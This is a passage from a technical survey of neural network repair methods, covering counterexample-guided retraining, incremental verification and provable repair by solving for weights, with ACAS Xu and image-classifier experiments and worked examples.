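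The SpecRepair paper compares its tool with others on 36 repair tasks for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a limit of three hours per task. The original training data is not public, so the paper measures accuracy as how often the repaired network gives the same advice as the original on random inputs.

| Tool | Repaired (of 36) | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
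| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 3 hours |

nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It was much faster and repaired one more network, but it changed the advice on about one input in eight. DL2 adds logical requirements to the training error without a final proof, and most of its networks still broke the requirement. Counting only proofs would have put nRepair first, which is why accuracy has to be part of the comparison.

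All 28 of SpecRepair's successes were for property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. It failed on the other three tasks, including one that combined five properties. The paper also lists an accuracy of only 14.5% for one repaired network, which the median doesn't reveal. That figure may be a misprint, because the network's scores changed about as little as those of the others.

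Each task was to make a digit-recognition network's classification of one image robust to small changes in its pixels. SpecRepair succeeded on all 100 tasks, but the network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. When each task covered ten images at once, it succeeded on all ten groups, and accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 images at once, it succeeded on three of the four groups. The proofs cover only small changes to the chosen images, so they do not show that the network became more robust on others.

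On a network for small colour photographs, SpecRepair succeeded on 88 of 100 tasks. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%, perhaps because the repair included more training on the ordinary data.

### Whether the loop always ends

Alternating between retraining and verification could continue forever, with each repair creating a new violation. Boetius and colleagues studied an idealised version of this loop. In each round, the repair step finds the weights that minimise J while satisfying the bound on every counterexample found so far. The verifier then returns the input with the largest violation, and the loop ends when no input violates the bound.

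If this loop ends, its result is the best possible repair. Any weights that satisfy the bound on the whole region also satisfy it on the listed counterexamples, so they cannot have a smaller J than the best weights for the list. In practice, retraining rarely finds the best weights for the list, so the repair may not be the best possible.

Whether the loop is sure to end depends on the model and the input region:

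| Model | Input region | Always ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | No |

The two positive results assume linear requirements, such as an output bound. In a linear model, the largest violation is always at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually runs out of new counterexamples. The same argument works for a single neuron because its output only rises or only falls as each input increases. In a larger network, the worst input can be anywhere in the region and move each time the weights change.

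Whether the loop always ends is unknown for networks with bounded inputs, the most useful case, which includes both the robot-arm and aircraft networks. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to networks that choose actions, and likewise guarantees safety only if the loop ends.

The positive results also depend on the verifier returning the worst counterexample. Most verifiers stop at the first one they find, and Boetius and colleagues show with a one-parameter model that this can keep the loop running forever. The model computes

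ν(x) = θ − x

for x between 0 and 1. Its output must be at least 0, and the repair should keep θ as close to 0 as possible. The right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the largest violation starts at θ = 0 and returns x = 1, so the first repair sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. But a verifier that accepts any violation might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ never passes 1/2.

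Boetius and colleagues ran SpecRepair's retraining method both with verifiers that stop at the first counterexample and with verifiers that search for the worst one, and never observed an endless loop. They report that stopping at the first counterexample made the whole repair faster in 86% of cases on a digit-recognition network and 97% on the aircraft networks. Searching for the worst one led to fewer rounds in 56% and 79% of cases respectively, but each search took so long that the whole repair was usually still slower.

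A fast attack can be better than either. On the digit network, Boetius and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack until it found no more violations, then called the verifier. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations, which made repair much faster overall.

Their theory also led to a better method for linear models. Since only the corners matter, a program can impose the requirement at every corner from the start and solve directly for the best weights, without a loop. They tested this on small models that predict where a database stores a record. With the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met the requirement after the direct method and 58% after SpecRepair. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so SpecRepair missed about a fifth of the models that could meet the limit. A failed retraining loop is therefore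 weak evidence that a network cannot be repaired.

### Verifying again after the weights change

Every new set of weights needs a new proof. For the robot arm, the solver took less than two seconds in total over a whole repair. But for property 2 of the aircraft networks, ten rounds at Reluplex's average speed would take more than six hours. Guidotti concluded that repeated retraining and verification can work only on small networks. Attacks reduce the number of verifier calls, but the last call still has to prove the bound, which usually takes longer than finding a counterexample.

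Reusing earlier proof work could save some of this time, but much of that work depends on the weights. Suppose two ReLU neurons have these pre-activations:

- y₁ = x
- y₂ = −x − 0.1

Suppose the pre-activations of two neurons can't both be positive for any input x. A verifier may then learn a clause that rules out both neurons being active. If retraining changes the second neuron's bias from −0.1 to 0.1, both pre-activations are positive at x = 0.05. A verifier that kept the old clause could discard a branch containing a real counterexample and wrongly report the bound as proved. The guarantee that Elsaleh and colleagues give for reusing clauses therefore applies only while the network stays the same.

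The tree of case splits is safer to reuse. It records which neurons the verifier split on, and its branches cover every case whatever the weights are. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, which uses the old tree to guide the verification of a changed network with the same architecture. In one of the paper's examples, the original search made four splits and computed bounds nine times, once for each node in the tree. Starting from the tree's five leaves could reduce this to five computations if the bounds there are still tight enough. Otherwise, the verifier has to split further.

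This works best when the old and new networks behave similarly, so that the same splits remain useful. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reuse earlier splits, but search first where a counterexample seems most likely. Their tool, Olive, clearly outperformed IVAN on queries with a counterexample and matched it on queries where the property held. Olive should therefore help most in the early rounds of a repair loop, before the network is safe.

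Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, examined what a mixed-integer solver can reuse from an earlier query. If only the constants in the constraints change, as when an engineer widens the input range, the solver can adapt its old bounds on the objective. Changing the weights alters the coefficients that multiply the variables. The solver can then reuse the shape of its search tree, but its old bounds and cutting planes may be wrong, and it has to solve the linear programs again.

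Reuse still often saved time in Bosman and colleagues' experiments, including some in which the network had changed. It also let the solver finish some queries that it could not answer from scratch within the time limit. But they used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that they do not consider a state-of-the-art baseline for verification. Whether the leading verifiers would gain as much remains to be tested.

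Within one round of a repair loop, the weights stay fixed, so a verifier can safely reuse work from one query in another. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on a loop for a spacecraft-docking controller. The loop trains a second network to certify that the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states, and retrains this network on every counterexample. Of the 680 queries in the complete run, 491 required the verifier to divide the input region. Passing learned clauses from each region to its parts reduced the average time for these queries from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

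Sharing proofs can also waste time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that stores a box of neuron values from the middle of a network after proving that every value in it leads to a safe output. If a later query's values fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In one set of tests, a fixed version made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks, but 1% to 14% slower on others, where few queries fitted inside the box. The researchers' version tries a small sample of queries first and turns sharing off if it seems unlikely to help.

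Such a box depends only on the layers after it, so it would remain valid if a repair changed only earlier layers, but ordinary retraining changes every layer.

Another option is to prove a bound on how much the new network's output differs from the old one's. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this approach for networks that engineers prune and retrain after validation. If the old robot-arm network stays within ±0.575 metres and the new output never differs from the old by more than 0.01, the new network stays within ±0.585. The comparison cannot prove a tighter bound than the old one, so it cannot replace the check on the property that failed. But it can prove that the repair preserved the network's behaviour in regions where the old network was already correct, while accuracy on test data is only evidence of this.

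## Repair by solving for new weights

An engineer can ask a solver for weights that satisfy the bound instead of retraining the network until it does. If the solver succeeds, the new weights are certain to meet the conditions in the query. Some methods can also prove that no suitable weights exist, which a failed retraining run cannot prove. The difficulty is writing conditions that a solver can handle.

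### Why repair is harder than verification

Verification searches for one input that violates the bound, whereas repair must find weights that satisfy the bound for every input. The solvers described so far look for one solution to a set of conditions and have no direct way to handle "for every". Making both the weights and the inputs unknown in a single query doesn't help, because the solver would only have to find weights that work for one input.

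Solving for the weights also makes the arithmetic harder. When the weights are fixed, a neuron's pre-activation is a linear expression such as 0.3x. If the weight w is also unknown, the expression becomes w · x, a product of two unknowns. The next layer multiplies this by another unknown weight, so even a network with no activation functions contains terms such as w₂ · w₁ · x.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows how much these products matter by studying a related question, whether errors in the stored weights could let some input break a requirement. For a network with no activation functions and fixed weights, a linear program can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. Once the weights can vary, even by a tiny amount, the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real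 numbers. A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming therefore can't be turned into a repair tool just by adding the weights as variables.

Repair tools solve restricted versions of the full problem. They may cover only a finite list of inputs, change only one layer, or prevent neurons from switching between active and inactive.

### Changing only the output layer

The simplest restriction is to fix the inputs and change only the output layer. Consider again the network from the refinement example, with x between 0 and 1:

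ν(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x)

Suppose its output must now stay at or below 0.55. The network breaks this bound at x = 1, where it outputs 0.581. At that input the two activations are 0.7311 and 0.8808, and they stay the same however the output layer changes. If a and b are the changes to the output weights and d is the change to the bias, the requirement at x = 1 is

(2 + a) × 0.7311 + (−1 + b) × 0.8808 + d ≤ 0.55

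This is linear in a, b and d. To find the smallest repair, the engineer adds the condition that all three changes lie between −M and M, and a linear programming solver minimises M. Here the answer is easy to find by hand. The output has to fall by 0.0313, and lowering all three numbers by M lowers it by (0.7311 + 0.8808 + 1) × M, so M is 0.012. The repaired network is

ν(x) = 1.988σ(x) − 1.012σ(2x) − 0.012

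The sigmoid causes no difficulty because the program uses only its values at x = 1. The same calculation would work for any activation function.

So far the repair is guaranteed only at x = 1, so the engineer has to check the whole interval again. The new output dips slightly just above x = 0 and then rises, so it is largest at one of the two ends. The output is 0.476 at x = 0 and 0.54998 at x = 1, which means the bound holds on the whole interval.

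This would be hard to prove with a solver, however, because the smallest repair stops as soon as the output reaches the limit, which leaves a gap of only about 0.00002. NeVer's boxes would have to be about 0.00004 wide to prove the bound. If the engineer instead requires an output of at most 0.54 at x = 1, the changes grow from 0.012 to 0.016, but boxes of width 0.02 are enough. A margin also protects against rounding. The exact value of M is 0.01199, and rounding it to 0.01 instead of 0.012 would leave the output at 0.555.

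The repair also changes outputs that were already acceptable. It lowers the output by 0.024 at x = 0, almost as much as at x = 1. Suppose the output also had to stay at or above 0.48. The original network meets this limit everywhere, but the repaired one falls below it at x = 0. Adding a condition for x = 0 and solving again changes both weights by about 0.0185 and the bias by about 0.0015. The output then meets both limits at the ends of the interval, but it dips to 0.478 near x = 0.19. A third program that includes this input leaves the lowest output within 0.0001 below the limit, and adding a small margin would close that gap.

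This is the same loop as retraining on counterexamples, except that a linear program replaces the training step. The program solves each round exactly, but new violations can still appear between the listed inputs.

### Finding the smallest change with a verifier

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, showed that an ordinary verifier can also find weight changes for a hidden layer. For a fixed input, the layers before the changed one produce fixed numbers, and the layers after it have fixed weights, so the unknown weight changes can be treated as the inputs of a new network.

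Their example has two inputs, 3 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

- z₁ = ReLU(3 − 2 × 4) = 0
- z₂ = ReLU(2 × 3 − 4) = 2

The score for class 1 is z₁ − z₂ and the score for class 2 is z₂ − z₁, so the network chooses class 2. Suppose the right answer is class 1. If the four weights of the hidden layer change by w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, the neurons become

- z₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)
- z₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

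The inputs 3 and 4 now serve as weights, and the weight changes serve as inputs. The verifier searches for changes between −δ and δ that make the score for class 1 at least as high as the score for class 2, and a binary search finds the smallest δ that works. In this example, the smallest δ is 2/7, or about 0.29, and changes of that size lower z₂ to 0. Changing the output layer instead would require a δ of 1. Both repairs only make the scores equal, so an engineer would require class 1 to win by a small margin.

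To correct several inputs at once, the query needs one copy of the network per input, with the same unknown weight changes in every copy. The query soon becomes too large for a verifier. Changing only the output layer avoids this problem because no ReLU then depends on the unknown weights, so a linear program is enough.

Goldberger and colleagues tested changes to the output layer of a digit-recognition network with 150 hidden neurons. Its owner had trained it to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which help identify stolen copies. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would alter one of these labels. This is an attack, but a repair uses the same calculation.

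Small changes to the weights can greatly reduce the network's accuracy. Minimising the largest change to any weight reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to an average of 87% after one label had changed, and to 59% after five. Minimising the sum of all the changes gave a higher average of 94% after one label had changed, but accuracy fell to 56% in the worst case. In the paper's illustrated example, minimising the largest change altered almost all of the 1,500 output weights, while minimising the sum altered only one. Watermarks may be unusually hard to remove because the network was trained to retain them, so correcting an ordinary mistake may reduce accuracy less.

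The researchers also tried to repair the violation of property 8 that Reluplex had found in an aircraft network, alternating between repair and verification. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the third repaired network. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the violation extended beyond one small part of the input region.

*Minimal Modifications* allows changes in only one layer at a time. It proposes dividing the network into smaller ones, each with a single changed layer, and *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to several layers.

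### Repairing one layer with activation patterns

Changing a hidden layer is simpler if the solver can ignore the layers after it. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible by setting a target for the hidden neurons instead of the output. It records which neurons are active when the network classifies training inputs correctly, and uses decision trees to find activation patterns typical of each class.

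In their example, a layer has two neurons, and every correctly classified input of class 0 leaves the first inactive and the second active. The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0 but activates both neurons, and the network puts it in class 1. The first neuron's pre-activation for this input is

2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875

NNrepair looks for a change δ to the weight −1.5 that makes this sum 0 or less. It adds similar conditions for inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Changing the weight to −1.9 satisfies all the conditions, and the network then puts the input in class 0.

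In this small network the pattern guarantees the right class, because when the first neuron is inactive the scores are 2 times and 1.5 times the second neuron's activation. In larger networks the patterns come from data and may have exceptions. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds such patterns and tries to prove them with the Marabou solver. If a proof fails, the tool narrows the region, if necessary until it covers only a single input. A successful proof may therefore cover far fewer inputs than the pattern does.

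NNrepair uses the SMT solver Z3 to repair the network separately for each class. It then combines the repaired versions, called experts, by voting, comparing their confidence or merging their weights. Each expert satisfies its own conditions, but the combined network may not. For example, merging hidden-layer repairs averages their weight changes, and the result isn't always a correct repair even when each expert's repair is.

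The tool did best on a digit network that an attacker had trained to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner of the image. Repairing the output layer raised accuracy on images with the square from 10.4% to 55.9% but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 3.1 percentage points. On a similar network for small colour photographs, the gain was only 3.8 points. Repairs meant to improve ordinary accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any network.

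Z3 solved each expert's conditions within a minute, but collecting them took 15 to 60 minutes. For output-layer repairs, Usman and colleagues used five failing inputs, five passing inputs and five adjustable weights per expert. With larger numbers, the conditions often had no solution.

### Separating activations from values

A hidden layer is difficult to repair because each weight has two effects. Consider this network:

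ν(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The second neuron becomes active at x = 1. If its input weight doubles, it computes ReLU(2x − 1), which rises more steeply but also becomes active at x = 0.5. A solver therefore has to account for neurons switching on or off as their weights change.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates which neurons are active from the values they compute by using two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The value copy computes the output with those same neurons active, even if its own weights would activate different ones. The repair changes only the value copy's weights, so the output at any fixed input is linear in the weights of any one layer.

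At x = 1.5, both neurons in the example are active, and they stay active whatever the new weights are. If a and b are the changes to their input weights and c is the change to the second neuron's bias, the output is

−(1 + a) × 1.5 + (1 + b) × 1.5 − 1 + c = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Suppose the output is now −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, but it must be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. A linear program finds the repair with the smallest total change, which is a = 0.6, b = 1.133 and c = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2. If the program finds no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can meet the requirements.

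The repair makes the network's output jump at x = 1, which the two listed inputs don't reveal. The output is close to −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it, whereas an ordinary ReLU network's output is continuous. The jump occurs because the second neuron still switches on at x = 1, but its new value there is no longer 0.

The method also repairs individual inputs in sigmoid and tanh networks. For each neuron, the value copy replaces the activation function with its tangent at the activation copy's pre-activation. Before the repair, both copies have the same pre-activations, so the tangent gives the same value as the activation function and the two-copy network gives the same outputs as the original. After the repair, the outputs are linear in the changed layer's weights.

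### Repairing a region through its corners

For ReLU networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the guarantee from a list of inputs to a whole region. The activation copy divides the region into pieces on which no neuron switches on or off, and these pieces stay the same during repair because repair never changes the activation copy. The output is linear on each piece, so the largest violation on a piece is at one of its corners, and the program needs constraints only at the corners.

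In the example, suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The pieces run from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. The program has conditions for 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with two for x = 1 because the output may jump there. Setting a = −0.2 is enough. The output is then −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5. This proves the bound for the whole interval without a separate verification.

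The number of pieces limits the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an estimate that this number grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions. For an aircraft network with 300 neurons, that is about 90,000 pieces for a flat slice through the input region but more than two trillion for all five inputs. The researchers therefore repaired networks only on lines and flat slices.

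The first test compared the method with fine-tuning, which continues the training on only the inputs to be repaired. It used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and up to 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% of these correctly. The solver changed a single layer so that the network classified all 752 correctly. This took eight and a half minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also got all 752 right, but it took between 82 and 153 minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

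These figures somewhat overstate the solver's performance, because they describe the layer that turned out to lose the least accuracy. Trying all ten layers one after another took more than four hours. The solver repaired seven, reached the time limit on one, and proved that the other two could not satisfy the conditions.

The second test concerned a digit-recognition network that classified only about 20% of foggy images correctly. Each region was a line from a clear image to a foggy version of it, including every intermediate amount of fog. Repairing 100 lines involved 16,024 corners. Changing the output layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 65.5%, but lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.9 points. Changing the layer before it lowered accuracy on clear images by only 2.4 points but took 11 minutes.

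In the third test, the researchers repaired the aircraft network that Goldberger and colleagues had worked on, using ten flat slices of the region for property 8. Property 8 allows either of two recommendations, but a linear program can't express an "or", so at each corner of a slice the researchers required the one that the original network had scored higher. The repair took 21 seconds. It introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, and it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside the slices. The other 290 still violated the property, so it did not hold on the full region.

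### Keeping the original architecture

A two-copy network needs more computation, and software written for ordinary networks, including verifiers, may not accept it. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy. Their tool, APRNN, adds conditions that keep every affected neuron in a chosen state. For instance, if a neuron with weight w and bias b is active at x = −1.5, the program includes

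−1.5w + b ≥ 0

As long as this holds, the neuron's activation is −1.5w + b. The program can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Changing the later biases creates no products of unknowns, because the network adds biases instead of multiplying them by an activation.

These conditions are stricter than necessary, since a good repair might need some neuron to switch. Suitable weights may therefore exist even if the program has no solution. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, by contrast, a failure means that no repair of that layer exists in the value copy.

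To repair a region, APRNN first makes the network linear on it. Tao and colleagues show why this is necessary with the network

ν(x) = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5

The output must stay within ±0.1 for x between −1.5 and −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 for x between 1.5 and 3. Repairing the weights to meet these bounds only at the four end points gives 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2, which is above the 0.4 limit. The second neuron switches on at x = 2, so the output is not a straight line between the end points.

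APRNN solves the problem in two steps:

1. It changes the hidden layer so that no neuron switches inside either interval. The second neuron becomes ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which stays at 0 until x = 3.
2. It repairs the end points by changing the output layer. The output is now linear on each interval, so both intervals are correct throughout.

The final output rises from 0.1 to 0.4 on the right-hand interval. Outputs outside the two intervals are not protected in this way, and at x = 4 the output falls from 0.5 to about 0.22. To limit this kind of damage, the program minimises changes to the outputs at the listed points as well as to the weights.

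The running time grows only polynomially with the number of corners, but a box has 32 corners with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ with the 784 pixels of a digit image. Regions of images therefore have to be much simpler shapes, such as lines. Forcing a network to be linear on a large region may also leave the program with no solution or reduce the network's accuracy. The engineer can then try dividing the region.

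Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is faster, scales further and generalises better than Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool. APRNN can repair image classifiers as large as VGG19 and ResNet152, but it needs activation functions with at least some linear pieces, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, applies the architecture-preserving approach to transformers that classify images, with a guarantee that covers a finite set of images.

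### Repairing a region with output limits

A third way to repair a region is to use verifiers' over-approximations. These bound the activations for every input in the region, so the solver only has to find output weights that work for all activations within those bounds. This also works for sigmoid networks, as the example ν(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x) shows.

With boxes, σ(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.7311 for x between 0 and 1, and σ(2x) lies between 0.5 and 0.8808. The box model's largest output is

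2 × 0.7311 − 0.5 = 0.962

To bring this down to 0.55, the output weights and bias must each change by 0.185, about 15 times as much as in the repair at x = 1. The bound then holds on the whole interval, but the real output at x = 1 falls from 0.581 to about 0.10. Most of the change corrects an error in the model rather than in the network.

With straight lines instead of boxes, the limits are

- σ(x) ≤ 0.505 + 0.235x
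- σ(2x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.38x

As long as the first output weight stays positive and the second stays negative, the output is at most

(2 + a)(0.505 + 0.235x) + (−1 + b)(0.5 + 0.38x) + d

For any given a, b and d, this expression is linear in x, so it is enough to require that it is at most 0.55 at x = 0 and x = 1. Both requirements are linear in the unknown changes, and changing each number by 0.0191 satisfies them. This is more than the 0.012 needed to repair the single input, but it proves the bound for the whole interval.

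*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of limit in a tool called ProF, which repairs networks that give different decisions to people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or age. For each person in the repair set, the decision must stay the same for every value of that attribute. This requirement can also allow small differences in the other attributes.

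ProF first uses ordinary training to shrink the boxes that contain the last hidden layer's activations, so that similar people produce similar activations. It then solves a mixed-integer program for new output weights, using linear limits because boxes alone would often require excessive changes to the weights. Listing every corner of the region would take too long with many inputs, so ProF uses duality, a standard result in linear programming, to replace "for every input in the region" with a manageable number of conditions on the weights.

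The solution guarantees consistent decisions for the regions around the people in the repair set. The guarantee does not extend to the full data, but in tests on four standard datasets, ProF reduced unfair decisions there by an average of 96%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

Other recent tools combine training with verification. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds small modules to a network and trains them with a verifier's bounds until a region passes verification. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses networks that control physical systems, where one wrong output can affect all the inputs that follow.

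### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in which inputs their guarantees cover and which networks they apply to. In this table, "points" means a finite list of inputs.

| Method | Guarantee | What changes | Activation functions | Largest network tested | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | Points | One layer | Piecewise linear, or any if only the output layer changes | Digit network, 119,000 weights | 3 to 10 points on average to change one label |
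| Usman and colleagues | Points, for each expert before merging | One layer | ReLU in the tests | 890,000 parameters | Up to 4.2 points |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, points | Points | One layer of the value copy | Almost any | 727,626 parameters | 1.1 to 5.3 points with the best layer |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, regions | Lines and flat slices | One layer of the value copy | Piecewise linear | 88,010 parameters | 0 to 5.9 points |
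| Tao and colleagues | Points, and regions listed by their corners | Several layers | Any with straight pieces | VGG19 and ResNet152 | The program minimises output changes |
| Ma and colleagues | Regions around chosen inputs | All layers by training, then the output layer by solving | Any that a verifier can bound | Classifiers for four fairness datasets | Ordinary training data helps to limit it |

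The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks. For example, correcting a network's outputs for 752 difficult photographs is a larger task than changing one label.

The robot-arm network of 2010 has fewer repair options than the table suggests. Its output layer has only three weights and a bias, so a linear program could correct a list of counterexamples almost instantly, and a verifier could then check the whole input box. But with only four numbers to adjust, the linear program might have no solution once the list grew, or might correct the counterexamples only by making the network less accurate elsewhere. Changing the hidden layer would allow more freedom, but the region methods based on corners don't work for the network's sigmoid neurons.

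The verifier must recheck properties that held before the repair. This is easier when the repair changes only the output layer, because the hidden neurons stay the same and the verifier can reuse the ranges it has already computed for them.

### When retraining is the better choice

Retraining tends to be better when the errors have a common cause and the engineer wants to correct it beyond the listed inputs. In the clearest example, the fog experiment, fine-tuning with a suitable learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, raised accuracy on other foggy images to 79.5%, compared with 65.5% for the better of the two solver repairs. Fine-tuning took 1.6 seconds and lowered accuracy on clear images by 3.2 points.

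That result depended heavily on the learning rate. With a higher rate, fine-tuning on the same lines lowered accuracy on clear images by 31.4 points, and a run with 50 lines failed after half an hour. The solver has no learning rate. Fine-tuning also trained only on samples from each line, so it gave no guarantee for amounts of fog between those samples.

Another reason to retrain is to improve general accuracy. NNrepair's gain of at most 0.2 percentage points is not surprising, because its conditions describe a few failing inputs and contain little information about the whole task. New training data would usually improve accuracy more. Retraining is also more practical if the region has too many dimensions for the corner methods to run quickly enough, or if the counterexamples are scattered, as in the aircraft network that Goldberger and colleagues could not fully repair.

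Solving for weights is more attractive when the original training data is unavailable, when only a few inputs are wrong, or when the correction must be certain. It also suits a network that has already passed other checks, although the watermark experiment shows that a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

If neither a guarantee nor retraining is practical, an engineer can search for better weights by trial and error. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates which neurons contribute most to the errors and adjusts only those. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that methods based on constraint solving often scale poorly to large networks and may work only with particular activation functions. Their method typically reduced accuracy by less than 2% and removed hidden triggers and unfair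 decisions better than earlier tools, but it does not prove that the repaired network satisfies the property.

An engineer can also use a solver's failure to decide when to retrain. In the aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method proved that changing any single layer other than the last could not correct the ten slices. If the last layer had failed too, the engineer would have known that adjusting one layer of the value copy was not enough, and could have retrained without trying more settings.
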